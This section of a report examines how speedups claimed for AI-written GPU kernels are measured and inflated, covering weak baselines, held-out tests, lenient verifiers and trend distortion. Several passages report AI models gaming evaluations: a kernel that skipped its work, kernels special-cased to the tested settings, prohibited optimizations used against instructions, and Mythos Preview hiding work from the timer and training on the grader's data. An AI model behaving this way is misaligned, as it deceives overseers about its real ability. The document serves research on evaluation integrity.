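The earlier minimum of 0.138 milliseconds for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices on an H100 was calculated this way. Each of the 4,096² numbers in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 2 × 4,096³ operations. The chip's peak rate is 990 trillion operations per second. Moving the three matrices, at two bytes per number and 3.35 trillion bytes per second, takes less time than the arithmetic, so the arithmetic sets the minimum. A reported time below 0.138 milliseconds indicates an error.

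The same calculation sets a ceiling on the speedup:

largest possible speedup = reference time / minimum time

If PyTorch takes 0.2 milliseconds for this product, no kernel that does the full calculation in BF16 can be more than 1.45 times faster. A reported speedup of 3 would mean a time of 0.067 milliseconds, so either the timing is wrong or the kernel isn't doing the stated work. The achievable speedup is even lower than 1.45, because that limit assumes no launch overhead and perfect use of the chip. The lab considers even a result at the limit a reason to look more closely.

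This check would have caught the fake ReLU kernel without any new test inputs. The task's input has 4,096 × 393,216 numbers of four bytes each, so reading it and writing the answer moves about 12.9 billion bytes. An H200 can move 4.8 trillion bytes per second and therefore needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. For a speedup of 374, PyTorch's ReLU would have had to take about a second, but KernelBench v0.1's ReLU task takes about 7 milliseconds even on an H100, which has slower memory.

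Distance from the limit, meaning a kernel's time divided by the minimum time, is easier to compare across studies than speedup is, because speedup depends on the speed of the old code as well as the new kernel. Suppose a kernel computes the matrix product above in 0.2 milliseconds. Its speedup is 10 over code that takes 2 milliseconds and 1.25 over code that takes 0.25, but in both cases it takes 1.45 times the minimum. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between speedup and distance from the limit (r = 0.10). The limit also stays the same when PyTorch or a chip maker's library improves.

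Distance from the limit can also be a misleading measure of a kernel's quality. Analysts usually calculate the minimum time from the operations in the reference code, but a kernel may be able to skip some of them. If one of the two matrices above were diagonal, a kernel could scale the rows of the other in about 0.02 milliseconds, seven times faster than the supposed minimum, without cheating. The limit can also be unreachable in practice, because chips slow down when they overheat or hit a power cap. Some operations can get much closer to it than others, so a kernel that takes twice the minimum time may be excellent for one task and poor for another.

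A kernel's distance from the hardware limit also doesn't show whether anyone needs the kernel. A kernel very close to the limit adds nothing if the chip maker's library is just as close, and a large improvement matters little if the operation takes up a tiny part of a model's running time. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) says earlier studies did not measure that share. *Correct but Slow* (Li, Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) recommends judging a single kernel against both the hardware limit and the best available library. In its set of 22 kernels, the two checks together flagged every correct but inefficient one, including one that passed KernelBench's correctness check but ran more than 300 times slower than PyTorch.

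## Whether the gains hold outside the benchmark

Even against a fair baseline, a speedup is measured only on the inputs and chip used in the test. People who use the kernel may run it with longer texts or larger batches, on another chip, or in a program that runs on many GPUs. It may then give wrong answers or lose its speed advantage. Researchers check for both problems with held-out tests, which run a kernel on inputs or settings that the AI system neither saw nor received feedback on.

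### Kernels tuned to their tests

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) ran held-out tests on 22 kernel tasks for Apple chips. Ten came from scientific computing, such as fluid simulation, and twelve from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each tried to speed up a working kernel over 10 to 15 rounds. In each round the model proposed a new version, and a program reported its speed and correctness on a few settings, typically three problem sizes. The new version replaced the old one if its average score was higher. Gallego then tested the final kernel on one setting that had never appeared in the feedback, such as a new size, a different kind of arithmetic or unevenly distributed data.

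Of 65 completed runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5 percent faster than the original on the tested settings. On the held-out setting, 16 of these 53 kernels (30 percent) either gave wrong answers or fell short of a 5 percent gain.

| Why the gain disappeared | Wins | Example: speedup on tested settings | Same kernel on held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code tuned to the tested settings | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
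| Wrong answers in code that the tests never ran | 2 | 36.5 | wrong |
| A method suited only to the tested sizes or data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| No room for improvement on the held-out setting | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

The 8.14 comes from a cryptographic task in which a parameter called the degree was 2 in every tested setting. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left the general path slow. The held-out setting had degree 3, so it used the slow path. Similarly, GPT-5.5 sped up a Fourier transform 2.95 times at the tested sizes but used a much slower method for any other size, so the kernel ran at 0.23 times the original speed at the held-out size.

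Most failures were milder. Of the 14 failing kernels that still gave correct answers, 12 ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the original speed, so users would have lost the advertised gain but little more. In the two cases in the table's last row, the original code was already close to the hardware limit on the held-out setting, so these aren't really failures of the kernel.

Nobody had asked the models to exploit the test, but selection alone can produce this result. Suppose a change makes the kernel 10 percent faster on the tested settings but 20 percent slower on all others. The search keeps the change because it measures speed only on the tested settings. After five such changes, the kernel runs at 1.61 times its original speed on the tested settings and 0.33 times its original speed on the others.

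One of Opus 4.7's kernels failed to generalize, with no sign that the model intended this. The model rewrote a multiplication routine to use small lookup tables, which made the kernel 2.1 times faster. The held-out setting used the same routine fifteen times per thread instead of three, so the kernel ran out of fast storage and slowed to 0.34 times the original speed. The model never mentioned that setting in ten rounds of written reasoning.

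Unlike the fake ReLU kernel, which skipped its work, a kernel tuned to its tests does all of the work, and its speedup is real for the tested inputs. Stricter checks or more careful timing on those inputs would therefore reveal nothing. The distinction is less clear when a model writes that it is optimizing for the benchmark, as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 sometimes did. Gallego's instructions required code that worked for any setting, and for the degree task they also forbade fixing the setting's values at compile time. Opus 4.7's kernel met these requirements by reading the degree at run time and choosing the fast path if it was 2.

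Gallego also calculates how far a search could inflate a score in the worst case. If the test settings are a random sample of those that matter, then with probability 1 − β a kernel's score overstates its true average by no more than

r = B × √( ((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N )

Here B is the range of possible scores, k is the number of bits of feedback and N is the number of test settings. Even if each of ten rounds revealed only whether the new kernel was better, three settings would give r = 1.33B at 95 percent confidence, which is more than the whole range, so the score alone guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1B would take about 530 settings, or about 67,000 if the model received full timings, as it did here. The formula explains why a separate held-out test helps much more than a slightly longer list of test sizes, though it doesn't predict that real scores are this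 inflated.

A held-out test works only if the model can't predict what is in it. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and in four cases a model wrote special code for it and passed. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the disclosure. Without it, the special code it had prompted disappeared, but about as many kernels passed (eight of nine, compared with seven with the disclosure). On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the disclosure, while the other two models went from failing to passing. Each condition had only one run, so much of this could be chance.

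The 30 percent figure is also uncertain. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a sample of that size would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 20 to 44 percent. All the wins also came from one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro. When Gallego repeated three of Opus 4.7's runs, one gain carried over again, one again failed to carry over but for a different reason, and the third run found no improvement. The sorting by cause is even less certain, because a language model did it and a second one agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

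### Why some kernels carry over better

*AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) found fewer failures when agents improved existing kernels. The team, from the chip maker AMD, gave coding agents 196 tasks of three kinds: speeding up a kernel in HIP (AMD's counterpart to CUDA), speeding up a kernel in Triton, and writing a HIP kernel from scratch to replace PyTorch code. The agents could see several input sizes and test their work on them. The team then ran each kernel on eight unseen configurations, including prime-numbered sizes, very long and thin matrices, and sizes from real models.

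| Task | Number of tasks | Geometric mean speedup on seen inputs | Still correct on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIP to HIP | 24 | 1.33–3.31 | 93.6–100% |
| Triton to Triton | 148 | 1.01–1.31 | 90.9–99.4% |
| PyTorch to HIP | 24 | 2.19–4.64 | 59.7–90.3% |

The ranges cover eight combinations of agent and model, and the last column leaves out cases that the original code couldn't handle either. Kernels that stayed correct on unseen inputs generally kept their speedups. On the Triton tasks, average speedups changed by less than 10 percent, and some agents' HIP kernels had larger speedups on unseen inputs than on familiar ones.

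The two HIP categories cover the same 24 operations, so the gap between them can't come from the choice of operation and probably comes from the starting point. An agent that edits a working kernel starts with code that already handles many sizes. An agent that starts from PyTorch has to decide how much memory to reserve and how far each loop should run, and it relies mainly on the visible inputs to do so. In one such task, Opus 4.7 wrote a kernel that achieved a 9.6x speedup but handled at most 32 rows, and it stopped with an error on an unseen input with 64. Editing a working kernel reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Opus 4.6 made an existing HIP kernel 28.9 times faster but limited it to 32 channels, and the kernel failed on an input with 37.

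The two studies roughly agree on correctness, despite Gallego's 30 percent failure rate. Gallego's models also started from working kernels, and only 2 of their 53 wins, or 4 percent, gave wrong answers on the held-out setting. The other failures were losses of speed. Younesian and colleagues report average speedups across tasks, in which large gains on some kernels can hide such losses on others. Gallego's search also had more opportunity to tune kernels to the tested settings. It ran for more rounds and kept only versions with higher scores, whereas the AMD team asked its agents for up to three versions.

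Harder held-out tests don't seem to explain the failures. In Gallego's scientific tasks, 7 of 21 wins (33%) failed in held-out settings that differed only in size. In the cryptographic tasks, 9 of 32 (28%) failed, even though the held-out settings often changed the arithmetic as well.

The PyTorch row matters most for interpreting headline speedups, because its tasks have the same form as KernelBench's. That row has the largest average speedups, partly because eager PyTorch is a slow baseline, and its kernels are also the least likely to work on other inputs.

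### Specialization and hidden failure

A kernel that works for only one input size isn't necessarily defective, because engineers specialize kernels on purpose. Fixing the size in advance lets them leave out checks and divide the work more evenly.

Whether this is safe depends on which sizes change in use. In *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded what kernels did on Alibaba's servers while the servers ran AI models for users. Some dimensions, such as the width of a model's layers, stay the same for as long as the company uses that model, so a kernel can safely rely on them. Others, such as the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads), change with every request, so a kernel that relies on them will soon receive an input it wasn't written for. The team's benchmark therefore keeps the fixed dimensions exact and varies the number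 of tokens from one to the number in a very long text.

KernelBench fixes every dimension, so it can't distinguish these cases, and a model that hardcodes all the dimensions still meets the task's requirements. The resulting speedup is real, but only for those dimensions. Presenting it as a speedup for the operation in general would be misleading.

How a specialized kernel behaves on other inputs also matters. If it stops with an error, as the one with the 32-row limit did, an engineer can send those inputs to the old code. If it switches to a slow general path, the run takes longer but the results are correct. Silent wrong answers are far worse, since they can ruin a long training run before anyone notices. In Gallego's study, the Gemini kernel with the 36.5-fold speedup gave silent wrong answers because a constant in its untested path was off by 5 in about 8.6 billion.

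A model can also handle several known cases well. On a task that chains hash functions, Opus 4.7 used the same optimized code for both sizes given in the instructions. Its speedup was 17.3x on the tested settings and 17.5x on the held-out one.

### Wrong kernels that pass the tests

Some kernels are wrong even on the benchmark's own inputs and still pass. Martínez and Sorensen (2026), in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, found a striking example in KernelBench v0.1. In its softmax task, each row of the matrix has 393,216 outputs, which add up to 1. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and e (about 2.72). Softmax divides each exponential by the sum of the row, which is at least 393,216. No correct output can therefore exceed

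e / 393,216 ≈ 0.000007

The verifier allows an error of 0.0001, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. It also passed a kernel that skipped half of the outputs, one that wrote every value one place too far to the right, and one whose threads could read data before other threads had finished writing it. Enlarging a benchmark's inputs to get better timings, as the Stanford group did for v0.1, can make this problem worse. A longer row divides the same total among more outputs, so the average output is smaller relative to the allowed error.

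Martínez and Sorensen, both at Microsoft Research, also found correct kernels that failed. On a task that adds about a million products, a textbook matrix multiplication differed from PyTorch's answer by up to 53.5, only because it added the products in a different order. With a more careful method of addition, the difference fell to about 0.03. Five AI-written Triton kernels failed because they used TF32, a lower-precision format that KernelBench's baseline doesn't use. They passed when set to use full precision.

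The pair argue that no set of tests is enough and that AI systems should supply a mathematical proof with each kernel. Using Claude models and a programming language that checks such proofs, they produced verified kernels for all 100 Level 1 tasks. For 14 of them, the proof covers the exact output. For the other 86, it ignores rounding error and shows only that the kernel performs the right calculation. Most of these kernels are slower than they could be, so the work shows that AI can write provably correct kernels, but not yet that it can make them as fast as companies need.

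A test with better inputs can still catch many bugs. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, assembled 24 small kernels, 15 of them correct and 9 with planted bugs modelled on mistakes language models are known to make. All 9 faulty kernels passed a conventional check at one fixed input size. Sarkar then ran each kernel 30 times in each of two number formats, with varied input sizes, and compared the results with a high-precision calculation. This caught all 9 faulty kernels and passed all 15 correct ones. The verdicts on these kernels and one additional pair were the same on five types of GPU.

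The choice of sizes made much of the difference. One faulty softmax kernel mishandled the end of a row whose length didn't fill a whole block. It failed 6 of 10 tests at awkward sizes and none of 10 at regular ones. Other planted bugs were much cruder. One kernel left out a factor of one half, which doubled its answers, and KernelBench's tolerance ought to catch that on ordinary inputs. The perfect score is therefore better evidence about Sarkar's test than about KernelBench's, and planted bugs can't show how often AI systems make such mistakes.

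Li, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring this in *KernelAudit*. They audited 470 kernels from the published results of Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer and CUDA-L1, along with some smaller collections, by varying the input values, shapes and memory layouts and repeating runs. They compared their findings with the verdicts of six existing verifiers, including KernelBench's. Of the kernels each verifier accepted from the two main collections, between 4.0 and 10.1 percent gave wrong answers in the audit, depending on the verifier. These percentages exclude kernels on which the audit reached no verdict.

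The audit failed 56 to 71 percent of the accepted kernels, mostly because they passed the central calculation to an existing library. Li and colleagues required the AI to write that part itself, but the original projects had no blanket ban on libraries. A library call can be correct and fast, so using one weakens the claim that AI wrote a new kernel but doesn't make the program less useful.

Both main collections date from 2025, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but they still make some. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues used extra test inputs to find faulty kernels that had passed KernelBench's standard tests. Gains may also not hold on a different chip. *KernelBenchX*, which ran its tasks on six GPUs, treats staying fast across different hardware as a separate challenge from being correct or fast on one GPU.

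### Closer to production

A kernel that passes all these tests may still be slower than what a company already uses. Yang and colleagues built a benchmark from their Alibaba recordings, with 30 operations in 440 shapes, and gave it to six coding agents. On the median operation, GPT-5.5's kernels ran 3.06 times as fast as compiled PyTorch but only 0.85 times as fast as the kernels on Alibaba's servers. Opus 4.7's figures were 2.29 and 0.99. Replacing the production kernels would typically have saved nothing, though a reader who saw only the comparison with PyTorch would have expected large savings.

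Some operations also matter much more than others. Five of them account for about 64 percent of the benchmark's estimated production time. The best agent's kernels reached 10.7 percent of the hardware limit when weighted by that time. Opus 4.7 did fairly well on operations limited by memory, with a median of 21 percent, but it reached less than 1 percent on those limited by arithmetic, which include the heaviest ones.

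These results probably understate what the models could do with familiar tools. The team deliberately chose FlyDSL, a programming language that barely appears in the models' training data, and ran the tests mainly on a non-NVIDIA chip. When Yang and colleagues built a more persistent agent with a library of optimization advice, it beat the production kernels on two attention operations. Other AI-written kernels have gone into use, including the AlphaEvolve kernel that helped train Gemini.

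Together AI's *ParallelKernelBench* (2026) tests the communication between GPUs that METR's 2025 study left out. In each of its 87 problems, drawn from real codebases, the AI must replace ordinary PyTorch communication with a kernel that moves data directly between GPUs. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 28 problems with one attempt at each, and 22 of its solutions ran faster than the original code. With three attempts, it solved 36, and 27 ran faster.

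Weaker models often wrote code that wouldn't compile, while stronger ones more often wrote code that compiled but gave wrong answers or left the GPUs waiting for each other forever. Running Gemini 3 Pro as an agent that could test and revise its code raised its score from 24 to 35, mostly by fixing simple errors. It stopped improving after about 20 steps. Together AI attributes the remaining failures to poor reasoning about how the GPUs coordinate and in what order they communicate.

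Although the AI models failed most of the benchmark, a few of their kernels were faster than anything publicly available. One, written by Gemini, speeds up a step in NVIDIA's software for training language models by reinforcement learning. No optimized public version of that step existed. Together AI checked this kernel and two others in 100 randomized runs on four H100 chips. One of the other two, GPT-5.5's kernel for a model called Hyena, lost some of its advantage on longer sequences. AI can evidently produce valuable kernels in neglected areas. The benchmark scores date from June 2026 and don't include Claude Opus 5 or later models.

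ParallelKernelBench still tests each program by itself. *FastKernels* (2026) tests communication kernels inside the models that use them, and requires all kernels to match production interfaces so engineers can paste them in.

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can speed up whole serving programs. Its 54 tasks come from real improvements to vLLM and SGLang. For each task, an agent receives the codebase and a description of the bottleneck and writes a change, which the benchmark compares with the human expert's. Agents often identified the right part of the code but failed to produce a working solution. Results also differed substantially between agents that used the same model, so some of the failures may have come from the scaffolds. The study dates from February 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview, and current agents may do considerably better.

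## Whether search effort and cheating distort the trend over time

Search effort and cheating have both been changing, so they may distort the trend in reported speedups as well as their size. If a benchmark always overstated speedups by the same proportion, the error would cancel out when a forecaster compared one year with the next.

Suppose the true average speedup rises from 1.5 to 2.0 in a year, a gain of 33 percent. If a weak baseline inflates both figures by a factor of 1.4, the benchmark reports 2.1 and then 2.8, which is still a gain of 33 percent. If the inflation grows from 1.1 to 1.4, the benchmark reports 1.65 and then 2.8, a gain of 70 percent. In general,

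reported growth = true growth × (later inflation / earlier inflation)

where growth means the later speedup divided by the earlier one.

Extending the reported trend makes the error larger. The true average speedup doubles every 2.4 years, but the reported figures imply that it doubles every 1.3 years. After two more years, the true average reaches 3.6x, while extending the reported trend gives 8.1x.

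Extra search effort alone can produce a false trend of this size. METR's more persistent agent raised the average speedup by 72 percent without a new model. Such gains from better scaffolds count as progress in what AI systems can do, but they distort estimates of how fast the models are improving.

### Anthropic's kernel task

Anthropic's kernel task is a good test of the claim because the company has given it to many models over time, and each has to make the same code run as fast as possible. Anthropic runs about 30 trials of each of its automated research tests and usually reports the best result. It published the first three scores below in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added the last in July 2026.

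| Model, oldest first | Best speedup, standard scaffold | Rough equivalent in expert hours |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 48.92 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 66.86 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 108.64 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 252.42 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 190 | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 399.42 | over 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 371.75 | over 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 430.93 | over 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 449.46 | over 40 |

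The hours in the table are based on Anthropic's estimates of one hour for a speedup of 4, eight for 200 and forty for 300. The system card for Opus 4.5 had only the first two estimates. Anthropic added the third in February 2026, in the same system card as the first score above 300. The hours for other speedups are based on the assumption that, between two neighboring estimates, each 1 percent increase in speedup takes a fixed percentage more time.

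On this scale, equal ratios can represent different amounts of progress. Raising the speedup from 4 to 6 takes an expert about 15 more minutes, while raising it by the same ratio from 200 to 300 takes 32 more hours. The largest savings are usually the easiest to find. If the original code runs in 1,000 milliseconds, the expert reduces this to 250 in the first hour, to 5 in the next seven hours, and to only 3.3 in the following 32.

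Whether progress seems to be slowing can therefore depend on the scale used. The best speedup grew about fivefold in the six months from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, then only 1.8-fold in the eight months to Opus 5. The equivalent in expert hours also grew fivefold in the first period. If the relationship between speedups of 200 and 300 continued to hold at higher speedups, Opus 5's score would be worth about 200 hours, so expert hours would have grown tenfold in the second period, with no real slowdown. The 200 hours is a guess, since Anthropic's estimates stop at a speedup of 300, but the apparent slowdown in speedups is no better a guide to the difficulty of the work.

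The scaffold also affected the scores more than a new model typically did. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 427, or 2.25 times its standard score. That is higher than Mythos Preview's score two months later and almost equal to Mythos 5's in June, both with the standard scaffold. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the model could do more than it did with existing tools.

A forecaster could draw two very different trends from these results. With the standard scaffold alone, the best score fell by a quarter from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, then more than doubled with Mythos Preview. The best score from any scaffold rose by 69 percent, then fell by 6 percent. Progress in April 2026 therefore appears to accelerate suddenly on the first measure and stall on the second. The standard scaffold gives the fairer comparison between models, but it may also have changed over time, because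 Anthropic refines its prompts by studying where models fail.

Anthropic's staff surveys also suggest that tools matter a lot. Of seven researchers asked about Sonnet 4.5, four said that most of their productivity gain came from Claude Code, the company's coding tool, rather than from the improvement over Opus 4.1. In a survey of 18 heavy users about Opus 4.5, most said they would rather lose the new model than lose Claude Code. Both surveys were small and recorded only opinions, but the opinions were about real work rather than a test.

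Opus 4.6 may not be worse than Opus 4.5, despite its lower score. Each score is a single best run, so one lucky run could account for the difference. Anthropic described Opus 4.6's performance with the standard scaffold as substantially higher than that of earlier models, which could be true if typical runs improved while the best one didn't. Both models' average speedups were above 100.

Even so, scaffolding changes are unlikely to explain the whole trend. The best speedup with the standard scaffold rose ninefold from Opus 4 to Opus 5. If gradual improvements to that scaffold had contributed as much as the experimental scaffold did for Opus 4.6, the models would still account for a fourfold rise. The forecasters' claim therefore holds for the trend's direction but not its rate.

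### Cheating that grows with ability

More search can also lead to more cheating. Anthropic used to run two other versions of the kernel task, which prohibited certain optimizations. Its scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to consider whether it could do more. Anthropic found that this often led recent models to use the prohibited optimizations, and that the grader accepted the results. The scores had come to reflect both skill and "willingness to violate instructions", so the company dropped both versions. It kept the hard version, the source of the scores above, because it has no such restrictions.

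In this example, the same prompting increased both search effort and cheating, so a forecaster who followed the restricted versions would have seen scores rise without knowing how much of the rise was skill. Cheating recurred in the next round of tests, when Opus 4.6 consistently used prohibited solutions in two kernel subtasks. People had found the earlier violations by reading transcripts, but an automated review by Claude caught these.

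Newer models also find new ways to cheat. Mythos Preview used two reward hacks that Anthropic had not seen before in these tests, though neither was in the kernel task. It moved work in the training test to where the timer didn't count it, and in a forecasting test it found the data the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such trials and had people review every top score.

Without those checks, the hacks could have badly distorted the trend. Mythos Preview's average speedup on the training test was about 52. If just one of 30 trials had shown a false speedup of 10,000, the average would have been about 384, and the newest model would have appeared to make a huge jump. Verifiers designed around older models' cheats are most likely to fail in this way, because the error appears only when a model is capable enough to find a new exploit.

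Excluding trials in which a model cheated can introduce a smaller error in the opposite direction. If a model cheats in 10 of its 30 trials, its reported best score comes from the other 20. A model that cheats more often therefore has fewer chances to get a high score without cheating, and its ability may look lower than it is.

### Errors that hide real growth

If verifiers improve faster than models learn to cheat, reported speedups understate the growth in true speedups. Suppose the true speedup again rises from 1.5 to 2.0, but stricter checks reduce the inflation factor from 1.4 to 1.1. The reported speedup then rises from 2.1 to 2.2, which is growth of 5 percent, while the true speedup grows by 33 percent.

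Changes of this size are realistic. GPT-5.5's average speedup on KernelBench was 1.43x with the original baseline and tests but 0.88x with the stricter ones. A forecaster who compared an old model's score on the original version with a new model's score on the stricter one would see no progress unless the new model's speedups were about 60 percent higher on the same version.

Anthropic's training test is a real example of a distorted trend. When Anthropic reran the test on one fixed processor, Opus 4.5's score barely changed but Mythos Preview's rose by 43 percent. The average speedup grew 3.7-fold between these two models on the corrected figures, compared with 2.6-fold on the earlier figures in the company's comparison, so the uncorrected trend substantially understated the growth.

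The same correction made little difference over the longer period from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview, partly because Opus 4's first score had also been too low. The earlier figures show 14-fold growth and the corrected ones 15-fold. A long trend with a large rise is usually more reliable than a comparison between neighbouring models, because a similar error is a smaller share of the total change.

The hardware limit can hide growth even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose the reference code takes 10 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 4, so no kernel that does the full calculation can have a speedup above 2.5. One model writes a kernel that takes 5 milliseconds, and a later model writes one that takes 4.4. The speedup rises only 14 percent, from 2 to 2.27, even though the later model removed 60 percent of the remaining avoidable time.

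Scores on Anthropic's kernel task have risen slowly since April, by about 12 percent from Mythos Preview to Opus 5. The models may be improving more slowly at this work, or the task may already have little room left for improvement, as seems to have happened with the easier training test. The kernel results give speedups but not running times, so outsiders can't calculate how close the best kernels are to the hardware limit.

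### Lucky timings and the best of many trials

Timings vary a little from run to run, so reporting the fastest of many runs of the same kernel overstates its speed. Mythos Preview did this in its 160 or so extra experiments on finished code, and described one result in its notes as a "lucky measurement". Its recorded best was 7.473 microseconds, but the stable median was 7.58, so the false speedup was 1.4 percent.

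Taking more readings wouldn't have improved the recorded best much. Anthropic describes it as an outlier of about two standard deviations, which implies that a typical reading differs from the median by about 0.7 percent. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of 160 readings should be about 1.9 percent faster than the median, and the best of 1,600 about 2.4 percent faster. A verifier can reduce the problem further by averaging, as KernelBench does over a hundred timed runs.

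Lucky timings are therefore a minor source of error compared with the others.

| Source of error | Example | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky timing | Mythos Preview's repeated runs | 1.014 times |
| Varying processors | Mythos Preview on the training test | 1.43 times |
| Weak baseline and tests | GPT-5.5 on KernelBench | 1.6 times |
| Different scaffold | Opus 4.6 on the kernel task | 2.25 times |
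| Exploit | GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel | 374 times, on one task |

Clerical errors can change a reported speedup more than timing noise does. Anthropic found that the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had listed the model's training speedup as 16.53, which was 26 percent below the correct figure of 22.33.

Timing noise is worse on an unstable machine. If readings typically varied by 10 percent, the best of 160 would appear about 36 percent faster than the median. Noise can also build up during a long search. If a system accepts 20 changes that each look 1.4 percent faster by luck and multiplies the apparent gains, it will report a 1.32x speedup for code that is no faster. Timing the final kernel against the original code would expose the mistake.

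Choosing the best of many trials differs from choosing the best of many timings because each trial produces a different kernel. The best kernel really is faster, and a user could run it, but its speedup still depends on how many times the model tried. Suppose that speedups follow a lognormal distribution in which about one trial in six achieves at least 1.65 times the median. The best of 30 trials will then typically be about 2.8 times the median, and the best of 300 about 4.2 times. Increasing the number of trials tenfold would therefore raise the reported best by about 50 percent with no change in the model.

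For the same reason, small differences between best scores mean little. Opus 5's record on the kernel task is only 4 percent above Mythos 5's, and a single good run could easily produce a gap that small. The average or median of all trials would better show whether a typical run had improved, and a company could report it alongside the best score without running more trials.

### Selection in what gets published

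Researchers are more likely to publish a speedup if it beats earlier results, which can create a rising trend by itself. Suppose ten groups in turn measure systems with the same true speedup of 2.0, and each measurement has a random error of about 10 percent. If each group publishes only when it beats the previous record, the published record will rise, on average, from 2.0 after the first group to about 2.3 after the tenth. This 15 percent growth would come entirely from random error and selective publication, even if every group reported its measurement honestly.

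Selecting which kernels to report can also distort the trend. A company that reports eight kernels, as Google did for MaxKernel, may have tried others that improved less. If it tries more kernels the following year and again reports the best eight, the average reported speedup will probably rise even if the system hasn't changed. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many kernels the company tried.

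Anthropic's kernel series is less open to suspicion of selective reporting than most, because the company published results that interrupt the upward trend. Opus 4.6 scored below Opus 4.5 with the standard scaffold, and Opus 4.7 scored below Mythos Preview. The series still ends selectively, because Anthropic skipped the task for Mythos 5.1. Developers often retire easy benchmarks and introduce harder ones, so a forecaster who follows only the tests in current use will keep seeing low scores that rise quickly.

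Selection can also make public progress look slower than it is. Public scores mostly come from models that companies release. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed two models it has no plans to release, and Axios described one of them as stronger. If companies increasingly keep their best models internal, the public trend will flatten even while progress continues.

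## How much a faster kernel speeds up AI research

A kernel speedup doesn't make research faster by the same factor, even if it was measured against a fair baseline and confirmed on the inputs a company uses. The kernel is only one part of a program, and running programs is only one part of research. The speedup of the whole program can be calculated, but the effect on research has to be estimated, and estimates differ widely.

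### Amdahl's law

Suppose a program takes a time T to run, and one kernel accounts for a share p of it. The kernel takes pT and everything else takes (1 − p)T. If an engineer makes the kernel s times faster, it takes pT/s, while the rest takes as long as before. The new running time is

(1 − p)T + pT/s

Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup of the whole program:

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

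Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup from a faster kernel is limited by p, the kernel's share of the program's original running time. If a kernel takes 20 of a program's 100 hours and becomes 50 times faster, it then takes 24 minutes and the program takes 80.4 hours, an overall speedup of 1.24. Even if the kernel took no time, the program would still need 80 hours, so the overall speedup cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 1.25 here.

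| Kernel's share of running time | Overall speedup if s = 1.23 | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 50 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 1.04 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 8.47 | 10.00 |

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes half of a program's running time saves more time than a fifty-fold speedup of one that takes a fifth. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about how much faster the whole program runs from a kernel's speedup unless they also know the kernel's share of the running time.

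When several kernels get faster, their new running times add up, so the overall speedup is 1/(p₁/s₁ + p₂/s₂ + ...), where each p is a kernel's share of the original running time, each s is its speedup, and the shares add up to 1. Benchmarks usually give every task equal weight instead, which can be badly misleading. Suppose one kernel takes 80 percent of the time and becomes 1.1 times faster, while another takes 20 percent and becomes 5 times faster. The geometric mean speedup is 2.35, but the program runs only 1.30 times as fast. This happens in practice, since *Kernel Forge* often found its largest speedups on operations that took little of a model's running time.

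The law also assumes that the parts of a program run one after another. In large training runs, chips often exchange data while they calculate. If the exchange takes longer than the calculation, the chips spend the time saved by a faster kernel waiting for data, and the real gain is smaller than the law predicts.

### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Few companies publish both a kernel's speedup and its effect on a real training run. Google DeepMind has done so for a kernel sped up by AlphaEvolve, an agent in which Gemini models propose programs, automatic tests score them, and the best ones become starting points for further attempts. The company's launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports that the 23 percent speedup of this matrix multiplication kernel reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

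AlphaEvolve improved the rule that chooses tile sizes for each matrix size and left the kernel's arithmetic unchanged. Google's experts had designed the old rule, and the company tested the new one on matrix sizes not used in the search. Weak baselines and narrow tests are therefore much less of a concern for the 23 percent speedup than for most published speedups.

Amdahl's law shows how large a part of training this kernel was. A 1 percent reduction means that the new training time is 0.99 of the old one, so

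(1 − p) + p/1.23 = 0.99

which gives p = 0.053, or about 5 percent. If "23 percent" means that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, the share is 4.3 percent. The rounding of the 1 percent matters more. A true saving of anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 percent would imply a share of roughly 3 to 8 percent. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes up much more of a language model's training than this, so the kernel presumably handles only some of it.

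If this kernel takes up 5.3 percent of training time, even an infinitely fast version would make training only 5.6 percent faster. AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts of the training program to have a large effect.

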